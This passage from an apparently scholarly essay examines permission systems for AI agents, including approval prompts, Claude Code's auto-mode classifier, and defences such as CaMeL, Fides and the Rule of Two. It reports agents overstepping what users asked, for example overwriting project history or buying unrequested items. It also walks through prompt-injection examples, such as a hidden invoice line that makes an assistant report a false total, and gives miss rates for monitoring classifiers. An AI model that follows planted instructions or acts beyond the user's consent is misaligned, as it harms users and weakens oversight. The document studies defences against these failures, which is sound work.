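The user does not have to foresee the whole task, because they write the second set of claims after seeing what the assistant found in the first stage. File names can reveal something confidential or contain a planted instruction, but the assistant cannot send anything out while it explores.

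Staging helps less when exploration needs nearly as much access as the task itself. To find every contract that contains a certain clause, the assistant might have to read all 40,000 files. The claims could still prevent it from sending the files' contents elsewhere, but they could no longer limit what it reads. A coding agent may have to run a program to find out which files the program opens, so even its first stage requires a sandbox.

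Each new stage can also require another decision from the user. Zhou and Zhang suggest letting one approval cover several related calls and reusing it while its conditions still hold. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends judging systems by the attacks they prevent, their wrongful refusals, and the burden they place on users. By that standard, a staged system that blocks every attack could still fail if it asks for approval so often that users stop reading the requests.

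## What default denial costs the people who use it

Premise 4 is that people will keep the claims narrow. Saltzer and Schroeder saw the difficulty in 1975, when they wrote that users would make mistakes if they had to translate what they want into a very different language. Their principle of psychological acceptability is that an interface should be so easy to use that people routinely apply the protection correctly.

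Default denial requires users to spend time writing rules, interrupts them while they work, and leaves tasks unfinished when it blocks harmless actions. Users can avoid these problems by loosening the rules or turning them off, but then they lose protection. Most of the recent evidence concerns coding agents, especially Anthropic's Claude Code.

### The work of writing rules

Before Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, adopted a more automatic system, its engineers kept lists of commands that Claude Code could run. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that the manager in charge found this tedious because he had to curate the lists by hand and the system rejected piped commands, in which one command passes its output to the next. Anthropic published the article, which features satisfied customers, but the complaint is believable because nobody can list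 every useful way to combine commands.

Some limits that are easy to state in English cannot be written as permission rules. Developers often put instructions for Claude Code in a file called CLAUDE.md, and *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security rules in such files with the controls built into the product. The controls could enforce an estimated 16.6 per cent of the rules, based on an automatic classifier. Even this is too high, according to the paper, because the classifier counted a match whenever a rule mentioned a command, path or domain that the controls could block, even if they could not express the rest of the condition. For example, "Never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains, which no permission pattern inspects, so the developer has to rely on an instruction that the model may ignore.

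People can also write a permission rule that doesn't settle whether an action is allowed. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a 25-dollar airport lounge pass. One group approved every action. A second group decided only the actions that a model had referred to them. A third began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

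| Who decides | Overreaching actions blocked | Prompts per person | Total time spent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The user, every time | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 s |
| A model, which refers some actions to the user | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| The user's own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 s |

The group that wrote its own rules blocked the least. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later, and they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 and "allow" rules had let through 15. The rules reduced the number of prompts, but once Yan counted the time spent writing them, the saving of about 13 seconds was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

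We can't tell from Yan's design why this group approved so much more than the people who saw every action. Recruitment for this group continued after random assignment had ended, so differences between the people in the two groups may account for part of the gap. The difference between this group and the model-review group was also not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The choice of "ask" matters more for premise 4, because even people with only four rules to write chose it most of the time rather than commit themselves.

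### Do people read the prompts?

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users accept 93 per cent of permission prompts. By August, the figure in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) was 97 per cent.

This doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfectly careful reviewer would also approve 97 prompts in 100 if 97 were harmless. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval. But people may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, which has little to do with safety.

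Anthropic's experiment with planted commands is better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 143 times, or in 13.6 per cent of cases. A classifier, a model that judges whether to block an action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

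The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The testers also rejected fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17 per cent early in the session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the result supported a change it wanted to make. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so none of their own code was at risk. They knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. A developer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous from their text, which favors a classifier that reads text. Even so, the setting alone can't easily explain a decline within the same sessions, and the decline fits NVIDIA's warning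 that users who approve actions all day stop reviewing them.

The people in Yan's study who were asked to approve every action did much better, blocking about 60 per cent of the overreaching ones. They saw only 18 prompts, seven of which should have been refused, and each prompt described the action in plain language. A developer in a long session may see a hundred harmless commands before a harmful one. Human review can therefore work when prompts are few and clear, but they are neither when an agent asks about everything.

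Many prompts also leave out what the user needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built Caper to supply the missing information. It runs each command in a sandbox with no network access and records which files changed and which connections the command attempted. A model then reads a short report and either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly destroyed a file, and on a harmless version of each task with exactly the same command. The approving model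 blocked 61.8 per cent of the harmless versions at least once without the report, and 1.0 per cent with it. The share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm also fell with the report, from 17.6 to 7.8 per cent.

The sandbox added about half a second to each command it allowed. Caper can only undo changes inside the sandbox, and a program could delay its damage until later. Wu and colleagues tested models as approvers, so we don't know whether tired people would read the report. But the dangerous and harmless versions of the command looked the same, so even a careful reviewer who saw only the command could not have told them apart.

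Organisations disagree about whether to keep people in this role. At a conference in October 2026, an official from US Customs and Border Protection said a human always has to be in the loop, while an official from the Agriculture Department doubted that agencies had the resources to keep someone involved at every step (MeriTalk, 2026).

### How people escape the prompts

Claude Code users can stop a prompt from recurring by writing an allow rule. The rule `Bash(python:*)`, for example, lets the agent run any Python command in the shell. Anthropic's August data show how people use this option:

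| What users had done by mid-2026 | Share |
|---|---:|
| Written a shell allow rule by hand | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| Allowed every shell command | 5% |
| Allowed an interpreter such as Python or Node | another 43% |
| Chosen "don't ask again" for the shell, or used the mode that bypasses checks | 62% of users |
| Started with checks bypassed | 25% of interactive sessions |

The 43 per cent had in effect allowed any code. Anthropic's wording is slightly unclear about whether the 5 and 43 per cent are shares of all active users or of those who wrote rules. If they are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a shell rule wrote one that allows nearly anything (48 of the 49.5 per cent). If they are shares of those who wrote rules, about half of them did, or 24 per cent of all active users. The share of users with a shell rule was also growing by about 5 percentage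 points every five weeks.

This is the strongest evidence against premise 4. These users could write narrow rules but often chose broad ones. Some of the bypassed sessions may have been reasonable, since Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends bypass mode for isolated containers and virtual machines, but the August figures do not include the number of sessions that ran there.

Stricter approval rules could make the problem worse. NVIDIA recommends asking the user every time an action would cross the sandbox's boundary and considers "allow once, run many" inadequate. It tries to keep these prompts rare by letting the agent read and write freely within its workspace, except for configuration files. If the work often crosses the boundary, the user still has to approve prompts frequently.

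A better prompt might lead people to write narrower rules. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, which lets users choose how broad a permission to give when an MCP tool needs one. If an agent wants to search for pricing data, the user can allow searches in the current file or in the sales folder, instead of all use of the search tool. Later calls within that scope run without another prompt. In a study, 16 participants gave these narrower lasting permissions 3.5 times as often as they gave tool-wide ones under the ordinary prompt. Fifteen preferred ConLeash and one had no preference.

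The study was short and had sixteen participants, so it cannot show how people respond after a month of interruptions. Users who grant more lasting permissions also give away more access than users who read and approve each call. But the result suggests that some users set over-broad rules because of the options they are given. When a prompt's only lasting option is "always allow this tool", a user who wants fewer interruptions cannot choose a narrower rule.

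### Auto mode: a classifier in place of the user

Anthropic's response was to take most of the decisions away from the user. In August 2026 it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. An action passes through up to three steps:

| Step | Actions it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed allow rules and the user's own narrow rules | Reading and searching files; whatever the user has listed | Runs |
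| Rule for the project folder | Writing and editing files inside it | Runs |
| Classifier | Shell commands, web requests, outside tools, changes elsewhere | Runs unless the classifier blocks it |

The classifier has two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the action with written reasoning and makes the final decision. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier. It also withholds tool results because an attacker might have planted instructions in them.

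When the classifier blocks something, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user. Auto mode also sets aside rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, because they would let commands skip the classifier. This spares users from having to edit many over-broad rules themselves, although Anthropic concedes that its list of them is bound to be incomplete.

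In the March tests, the classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Because the sample is so small, the true miss rate could plausibly be about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

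Auto mode did worse in outside tests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used requests that were deliberately vague about which branches, jobs or services the agent should touch. Auto mode missed most of the actions that went too far. Many of the missed actions were edits to files inside the project folder, which the classifier doesn't check. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their result with Anthropic's 17 per cent, because they designed the tasks to be hard.

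Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the comparison excludes sessions that were not flagged.

In another test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempted prompt injections succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even without auto mode, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09 per cent of the time on average, so the classifier had few attacks left to stop. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, asked for more independent confirmation.

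### What false blocks do to a long task

An error rate of 0.4 per cent sounds negligible, but agents make many calls. If errors are independent, the chance that a session of 200 calls meets at least one false block is

1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

The average would be 0.8 false blocks per session. In practice, false blocks probably cluster, because a task that looks suspicious once is likely to look suspicious again. Fewer sessions would then have a false block, but some would have several.

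The team at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, found a denial in roughly 10 per cent of session transcripts, which is consistent with a low rate of mistaken denials. Even if every denial was a mistake, a rate of 0.4 per cent of calls would produce this result in sessions of about 26 calls each. Some of Gusto's staff work in short bursts, so the 10 per cent and 0.4 per cent figures are compatible.

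When auto mode wrongly blocks an action, the agent can try another way, so a false block usually adds one extra attempt. If each false block ended the session instead, more than half of all 200-call tasks would fail. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. A person answering prompts in manual mode might face dozens of interruptions in the same session.

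Retrying doesn't save every task. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode on 682 coding tasks in which carrying out the request naively would cause harm. They used other companies' models for both the agent and the classifier, so they did not test the product as Anthropic ships it. Harm occurred in 14.8 per cent of tasks, versus 19.7 per cent when the agent ran without approval. Safe completions also fell, from 57.4 to 44.0 per cent, and a user would notice that lost work much sooner than the avoided harm. The runs without approval used a different agent harness, which may explain part of the fall.

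### Is auto mode default denial?

Auto mode arguably refuses any action that no valid grant covers, as default denial requires. It lists what may run without review, and everything else has to pass a check by a classifier. Under its instructions, the classifier treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A user who turns on auto mode has appointed the classifier to approve actions, so its approval could count as a grant.

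One cost of default denial is that it blocks harmless actions nobody anticipated. Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode denies any call that would otherwise prompt the user, unless an earlier approval or an installed extension permits it. In auto mode, the same call goes to a classifier that checks it against more than twenty kinds of forbidden behaviour, then accounts for exceptions and the user's intent. The call runs if the classifier doesn't flag it. Anthropic's documentation lists what each mode runs without asking, which is reads in the working folders and approved tools for `dontAsk`, and "everything, with background safety checks" for auto mode.

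The second argument is stronger. A registered claim fixes its limits in advance, but turning on auto mode fixes none, so nobody can check the classifier's later approvals against a set limit. Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted mistakes to end in a refusal that somebody notices, whereas when auto mode misses a danger, the action runs silently. Auto mode is better described as a default-allow system with careful review, though it does contain some firm prohibitions because a user's deny rules apply in every mode.

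A strict system that people often switch off may protect them less than a weaker one that stays on. Suppose the strict system stops every harmful action that nobody has registered, but people switch it off in a share *s* of sessions. If harmful actions are equally common in all sessions, it stops a share 1 − *s* of them. A classifier that misses 17 per cent of them but stays on in every session stops more if *s* exceeds 17 per cent. In Claude Code, 25 per cent of interactive sessions began with checks bypassed.

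The comparison is only rough, because those users were escaping prompts rather than a strict system, and people can switch off auto mode too. It also treats all harm alike. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and an engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he does so. Strict denial may cause almost no trouble in a payment system with a short list of legitimate actions, but few people would leave it on for a coding agent that needs a new command every minute.

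### Phones and websites had the same problem

Android once asked for all of an app's permissions at installation. The user could accept the whole list or cancel. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. In both studies, 17 per cent paid attention to the permissions when they installed an app. Only 3 per cent of the online group correctly answered three questions about what permissions mean, and 42 per cent of the laboratory group did not know that permissions existed.

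Felt and colleagues did not consider the system a complete failure. A fifth of the laboratory participants could describe in detail a time when permissions led them to cancel an installation. These people might protect other users by writing reviews, because all users of an app see the same list of permissions. But an agent's prompt concerns one person's files at one moment, and nobody else sees it, so people who read these prompts carefully can protect only themselves.

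Expertise does not solve the problem either, as Content Security Policy (CSP) shows. A website can use it to tell browsers which sources may supply scripts, and browsers refuse scripts from anywhere else. Its main purpose is to stop cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets code into somebody else's page. *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo et al., 2016) examined 26,011 different policies from about 1.7 million hosts and found that 94.68 per cent of those that tried to restrict scripts failed to do so effectively.

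Many of the web developers who wrote these policies had made the same kind of mistake as the users who allow Python. Some allowed all scripts written directly into the page, where an attacker's script often appears. Others allowed an entire domain that hosted something an attacker could exploit to run code. Of the 15 domains most often allowed as script sources, 14 had such a weakness. Weichselbaum and colleagues recommended dropping lists of domains and marking each legitimate script with a fresh, unguessable value. The browser then runs a script because it carries the right value, much as a bank accepts a transfer because the form contains the bank's secret. Developers no longer have to maintain a list of trusted domains, but they have to change how their pages load scripts.

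### Choosing a file as the grant

Designers of capability systems try to avoid the separate permission decision altogether. When someone picks a file in an "Open" window, they have already shown which file the program should use, so the system can treat that choice as the grant. The component that does this is known as a powerbox:

1. A text editor starts with no access to the user's files.
2. The user clicks "Open", and the editor asks the powerbox to show a file window. The powerbox is trusted software that can see all the user's files.
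3. The user selects `invoice-1.pdf`.
4. The powerbox opens that file and gives the editor a reference to it. The editor learns nothing about the others.

The user has done what they would do on an ordinary computer. They wrote no rule and answered no security question, yet the editor has permission to use one file. The shell command `cat < foo.txt` works on the same principle.

Stiegler, Karp and colleagues brought this approach to ordinary Windows programs with *Polaris* (2006). Polaris ran a program under a separate account with few permissions. When the user opened a document, Polaris gave the program a copy and carried any changes back to the original. A virus in the document could damage that document but not search the user's other files. The designers reported that this protection was enough to make security prompts unnecessary. Because Polaris worked with unmodified Windows applications,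 it avoided much of the rewriting that Capsicum requires.

*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) extended the idea to cameras, locations and other resources. The operating system supplies special buttons an app can place in its own window. If the user presses the camera button, the app may take a picture. The system draws the button and verifies the press, so the app cannot disguise it or press it for the user. Felt and colleagues describe the approach as building permission into actions users already take, instead of showing them warnings to review. Roesner and colleagues built a prototype and judged the approach promising for modern devices. It suits an app that acts when the user acts. An app that records a runner's location for an hour with the screen off needs permission for a longer period, and one button press gives little indication of how long that permission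 should last.

These designs do well on psychological acceptability because the user expresses the permission in the same terms as the task. They also satisfy premise 2, since the program receives a reference to the chosen file, but they depend on the user to choose it.

### When the agent does the choosing

A powerbox could work well for the message to Dana. The user drags three invoices into the conversation and picks Dana from the address book, which also shows which of the two Danas they mean. The harness turns these four choices into four claims. It would still need sensible defaults for details the user did not choose, such as the ban on attachments.

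If the user instead asks the assistant to find the March invoices, nobody has selected a file yet. The harness could open a file window with the assistant's three candidates already marked, but the user could then click "OK" without reading, as with any other approval prompt. An empty window would require the user to choose, but it would also make them search for the invoices, which is the work they wanted the assistant to do.

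Users can avoid repeated choices by selecting something larger, such as a whole folder. Developers who start a coding agent in a project folder have in a sense chosen that folder, and both auto mode and NVIDIA's guidance let the agent edit most files inside it freely. This permission is easy to give and understand, but it also covers everything else in the folder, perhaps including a file of passwords the developer had forgotten.

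Plan approval might fall between these two. A plan can list the folders, services and recipients that a task involves, and a harness could derive claims from the version the user accepts. Users make far fewer decisions this way, and the 39 per cent rejection rate for plans suggests that they do not accept them automatically. The rate does not show whether users check which files a plan would open, because a developer may reject a plan for choosing the wrong database without ever looking at the list of folders.

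## Harm done within the permissions granted

Premise 5 is that people can accept whatever the claims still allow. To test it, suppose the first four premises hold. The user has registered four narrow claims, which let the assistant read three invoices and send Dana one message of at most 200 characters, and the assistant has no ambient authority.

The invoices are for 1,200, 850 and 400 euros, a total of 2,450. One supplier has hidden a line in its invoice with an instruction to report a total of 7,450. The model follows this instruction, and Dana receives the wrong figure. The assistant reads only the files it is allowed to read and writes only to Dana, so the enforcement point correctly allows every call.

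The harm depends on what Dana does next. She may lose little if she only wanted a rough idea of March spending. But if she releases money because of the message, the supplier has influenced a payment without holding any permission on the company's account. A subject's authority includes what it can get others to do, and narrow claims limit only part of that authority.

### Four kinds of authorised harm

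| Kind of harm | Example | Why the claims allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong content in an allowed action | Dana receives a false total | The claim limits the recipient and the length, but any total fits |
| An allowed action at the wrong time | The assistant sends the total while the user is still disputing an invoice | The claim is valid until 18:00 |
| Allowed actions that do harm together | In a larger task, the assistant may read staff contracts and write to a supplier, and it sends the supplier a contract | One claim covers the reading and another covers the message |
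| A misjudgement of what the user wanted | The user wanted the total without tax, and the assistant included it | Both totals fit the claim |

An agent can do harm within its permissions without receiving a hidden instruction. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes attacks that contain only false data, such as a made-up news item that an agent copies into an email. A supplier could likewise print the wrong amount on an invoice. Harm can also occur without an attacker. Costa, Köpf and colleagues point out in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) that models misread users and make unnecessary calls even when all their data is trustworthy.

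### Choosing among legitimate permissions

Removing ambient authority does not prevent the false total, because the assistant used the right permission to write to the right person. It also does not stop the assistant from sending a contract to the supplier, because the assistant legitimately holds both of the permissions it uses, although nobody intended them to be combined for that purpose. Unlike Hardy's compiler, a model chooses which permissions to use as it works.

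One reply is that a narrower task leaves the model fewer permissions to choose from. Costa and colleagues found support for this when they ran prompt-injection attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark against an agent using GPT-4o. Without a defence, 152 attacks succeeded, but only 20 did when a model first removed every tool the task did not seem to need.

Removing tools cannot stop an attack that uses a tool the task needs, and it does not control the content of allowed messages. Even if the user restricts the assistant to sending Dana a whole number of up to six digits, it could still send any of a million different numbers, only one of which would be correct.

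### Tracking where values come from

Information-flow control adds a record that permissions lack. It labels each piece of data, carries the labels along as programs combine and transform the data, and checks them before the data goes anywhere. The idea dates from the 1970s. As *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains, the labels usually describe two properties:

- **Integrity** is whether the data comes from a trusted source. If one input is untrusted, so is the result.
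- **Confidentiality** is who may read the data. Only people who may read every input may read the result.

For example, suppose Dana and Omar may read the first invoice, and Dana and Lee may read the second. Only Dana may read a total based on both:

{Dana, Omar} ∩ {Dana, Lee} = {Dana}

Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. Under the confidentiality policy, a message may go out only if all its recipients may read everything that went into it. It stops the assistant from sending a staff contract to a supplier, even if the assistant may read the contract and write to the supplier. The policy allows the false total, because Dana may read all three invoices.

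The integrity policy allows a call with real consequences only if the decision to make it and its arguments depend on trusted data alone. This would block the false total, but also the correct one, since both come from documents that suppliers wrote. AgentCap's provenance check has the same problem with account numbers on bills. To let the task go ahead, the user has to accept untrusted content in the message. The mail program could still use the label to warn Dana that the figure depends on unverified supplier documents.

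### CaMeL: planning before reading

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented CaMeL in 2025. It builds on an earlier proposal by Willison to divide an agent between two models, so that the one that makes the plan never reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
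2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from an untrusted document, the interpreter gives the document to a second model. This "quarantined" model has no tools, and its answer becomes the value of a variable.
4. The interpreter tags values with their sources and permitted readers.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the arguments and their tags and allows or refuses the call.

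CaMeL's designers call the tags "capabilities", but a tag only describes a value and does not give anyone permission to use an object.

For the invoice task, the planning model might write a program like this, in simplified form:

```
total = 0
for file in [invoice_1, invoice_2, invoice_3]:
    text = read_file(file)
    amount = ask_quarantined("What is the amount due?", text, number)
    total = total + amount
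send_mail(dana, "March total: " + total)
```

An invoice may contain an instruction to mail the staff contracts to the supplier, but only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can return only a number. The program has no line that opens the contracts. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which gives machine-checked definitions of such defences, concludes that an injection cannot add a call under this design.

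Text in an untrusted document can still change the values in a planned call. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the total to the contact named in the invoices. A supplier could put the wrong address in an invoice, and the program would use it. A policy function can refuse the call because the address is tagged as coming from an untrusted document, but only if someone has written that policy. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) notes that CaMeL without policies keeps its two models separate but does not check data flows.

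CaMeL makes the false total somewhat harder to produce. The program sends each invoice to the quarantined model separately and adds the amounts itself, so text in one invoice cannot change the amounts from the other two. But the model may still return 6,200 euros for an invoice of 1,200, and Dana would again receive 7,450. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude this kind of harm, in which untrusted text produces misleading text.

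Tags can also miss information revealed by a choice. If a program sends Dana one of two fixed messages depending on a private file, Dana learns something about the file even though neither message contains anything from it. CaMeL has a strict mode that tags such dependencies as well, but in that mode an agent that has read anything secret could do very little that outsiders can see.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) identifies tasks that an agent cannot handle with a plan written in advance because the steps are in untrusted data, as when a user asks it to carry out the instructions in an email. The CaMeL-style check that Ameur and colleagues tested also refused many harmless tasks.

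### Fides: hiding only what is untrusted

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft designed Fides for agents that choose one step at a time. When a tool returns untrusted data, Fides stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model extract information from it.

If the planning model has to see the data to decide what to do, it can open the variable. Fides treats everything the model decides after that as untrusted, and its policies block many later actions. Fides can also limit a quarantined model's answer to "yes" or "no", and a policy may let the planning model act on that small amount of untrusted information. The AgentDojo tests did not include that feature.

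No attacks succeeded against Fides with its policies on. Without them, 21 succeeded, about as many as against the agent with fewer tools, so hiding the data was not enough by itself. Costa and colleagues reached the zero after inspecting the successes that AgentDojo had recorded and discounting some of them, including attacks that only change the agent's text, for example by making it praise a particular destination. They state that Fides does not defend against these attacks, so the zero is not evidence about the false total.

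The policies also stopped some ordinary work. These are the shares of tasks completed without attacks when the agent used o1, an OpenAI reasoning model:

| Environment | Tasks whose steps depend on what tools return | No defence | Fides with policies | Loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Office work | 5.0% | 70.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 points |
| Travel | 10.0% | 82.0% | 68.0% | 14.0 points |
| Slack | 42.9% | 87.6% | 54.3% | 33.3 points |
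| Banking | 43.8% | 96.2% | 56.2% | 40.0 points |

The loss was greatest where many tasks depended on what the agent read along the way. Four environments are too few to establish a pattern, but an obvious explanation is that the policies are meant to stop the agent from following instructions it reads in a file. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to do exactly that, such as when a user wants it to pay the bill in a file.

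Some of the loss came from the model. GPT-4o was worse at handling variables, and its losses ranged from 16 to 46 points. Newer models may lose less, but even a better model cannot complete a task that the policy forbids.

### When everything becomes untrusted

Labels normally only become stricter. After an agent reads one untrusted page, its next decision is untrusted, and so is whatever follows from it. Researchers call this label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) used a simulator to vary how many agents a system had, how they were connected and which tools each one held. These choices strongly affected how much useful work the labels blocked, but no arrangement could eliminate the loss.

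One remedy is to label more precisely. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced the model's output, whereas a cautious system follows a firm rule and assumes that they all did. On an agent using Qwen3-8B, a small open model, this usefully removed half of the unnecessary labels but missed a real influence in 3.9 per cent of episodes.

The other remedy is to allow exceptions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes two established kinds. Declassification permits a particular release of secret information. Endorsement lets a system treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose.

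Endorsement could stop the false total. If the company has its own purchase order for each invoice, ordinary software could compare the amounts and endorse an invoice only if they match. The supplier's 6,200 would not match an order for 1,200, so the assistant would report a problem instead of a total. This works only if the company has an independent record, and people read many documents because no such record exists. The system could ask the user to endorse the amount instead, but frequent requests would cause the approval fatigue seen with coding agents.

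Researchers have extended both designs. Zhou and Zhang describe multi-CaMeL, in which agents exchange instructions and data through separate channels, and SPIDES, which labels the parts of a web page before an agent clicks or types. They also describe Prudentia, which gives the planner the policies so that it can avoid steps that would need approval. *Language-Based Agent Control* lets the model that reads untrusted data use tools too, and uses labels to restrict its later calls.

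### Allowed actions at the wrong time

Expiry times and budgets restrict when and how often the assistant may act, but not the order of its actions. CaMeL's policies have a similar gap because each one applies to a single tool call as it happens. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team's agent that may disconnect a computer from the network only after the incident-response team approves. The agent must also close or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes, a requirement that no check on a single call can express.

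Their system, CaMeLoT, examines the whole plan before any tool runs. It translates the program into a diagram of possible states and uses a model checker, a program that searches every path through such a diagram. The approval rule looks like this:

AG(host isolated ⇒ approval given)

"AG" means the condition must hold at every point on every path. If the model checker finds a path that breaks the rule, CaMeLoT describes that path to the planning model, which tries to repair the plan. In the invoice task, a rule could forbid sending the total until the user has confirmed that no invoice is in dispute.

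Checking a plan in advance avoids running one that will fail at its last step. But CaMeLoT simplifies loops by treating them as if they could repeat any number of times, so it may reject some safe plans. It also cannot account for events outside the plan. If a supplier withdraws an invoice while the assistant is adding up the amounts, a correctly ordered plan still sends an outdated total.

*APPA* (2026) checks the order of actions during the run. Its rules for a tool can require that another action has already succeeded or has not happened yet. This works better when the plan changes, though someone still has to think of the condition and write it down.

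### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Some harmful combinations of permissions are common enough for general rules. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against giving one agent all three of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can use the three together to steal the data, and removing any one of them makes that kind of theft much harder.

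Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. In any one session, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it also covers actions that send nothing out, such as deleting a company's records. If a task needs all three properties, Meta requires a person's approval or another reliable check.

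Meta illustrates the choice with an assistant that manages a user's inbox. Each way of following the rule takes something away from the user:

| What the assistant gives up | How | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It reads mail only from trusted senders | Help with messages from strangers, including new customers |
| Private data | It works in an environment without any | Replies that draw on earlier correspondence |
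| Free communication | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | Automatic replies to everyone else |

An agent can sometimes change configuration partway through a task, for example by searching the web first and then losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. Meta concedes that some uses people want will not fit the rule, such as an agent that works in the background with nobody available to approve its actions.

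The invoice assistant satisfies the Rule of Two. It reads untrusted invoices and private files, but it can write only to Dana, whom the user trusts. Dana can still receive a false total. Meta lists misinformation in an agent's response and the agent's own mistakes among the harms that the rule does not address.

### Remembering what the agent has already done

The Rule of Two restricts what an agent can do in a session, whereas a system that tracks the session's history can restrict what the agent does next. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a gateway that records each type of action an agent takes. If the policy forbids combining "read confidential data" with "send externally", the agent may do either one, but after the first the gateway refuses the second. The policy can also forbid longer sequences in which no single pair looks suspicious.

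Muruaga proves that no allowed sequence of actions can produce a forbidden outcome if the policy forbids at least one pair of actions that the outcome requires. The gateway must also check actions one at a time, so that two agents cannot each complete half of a forbidden pair at the same moment.

In tests on the InjecAgent benchmark, the gateway blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed one pair from the policy, 39.9 per cent of the attempts succeeded, so the protection depends heavily on a complete list. Among 510 attacks that needed only one harmful action, 60.4 per cent succeeded even with the full policy. The gateway checks the type of an action but not whether its arguments are harmful.

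Muruaga also inserted harmful calls directly into an agent's work in AgentDojo, to imitate a model that an attacker fully controls. No attempt to send data out succeeded. Attacks that altered records or bookings succeeded 12.1 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent without the gateway. Most of the successful attacks used the same type of action as the user's task. If the user has asked for one calendar entry, the gateway cannot identify a second entry as the attacker's.

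In a further test, the full policy lowered agents' task completion rate by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved the high-impact actions. The history also resets each session, so an agent can read a file in one session and send its contents in the next. Keeping the history for longer would prevent this, but an assistant that read a contract on Monday might be unable to write to any outsider for the rest of the week.

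Many ordinary tasks, such as reading private invoices and mailing a total to an outside accountant, need a combination of actions that the policy forbids. Muruaga's design can lift the ban on such a pair for one session, based on the user's declared purpose, before the agent starts. That session then relies on the limits on files and recipients for protection. The history also cannot show whether the total is correct, because the assistant performs the same actions in the same order either way.

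### When the agent misjudges the user

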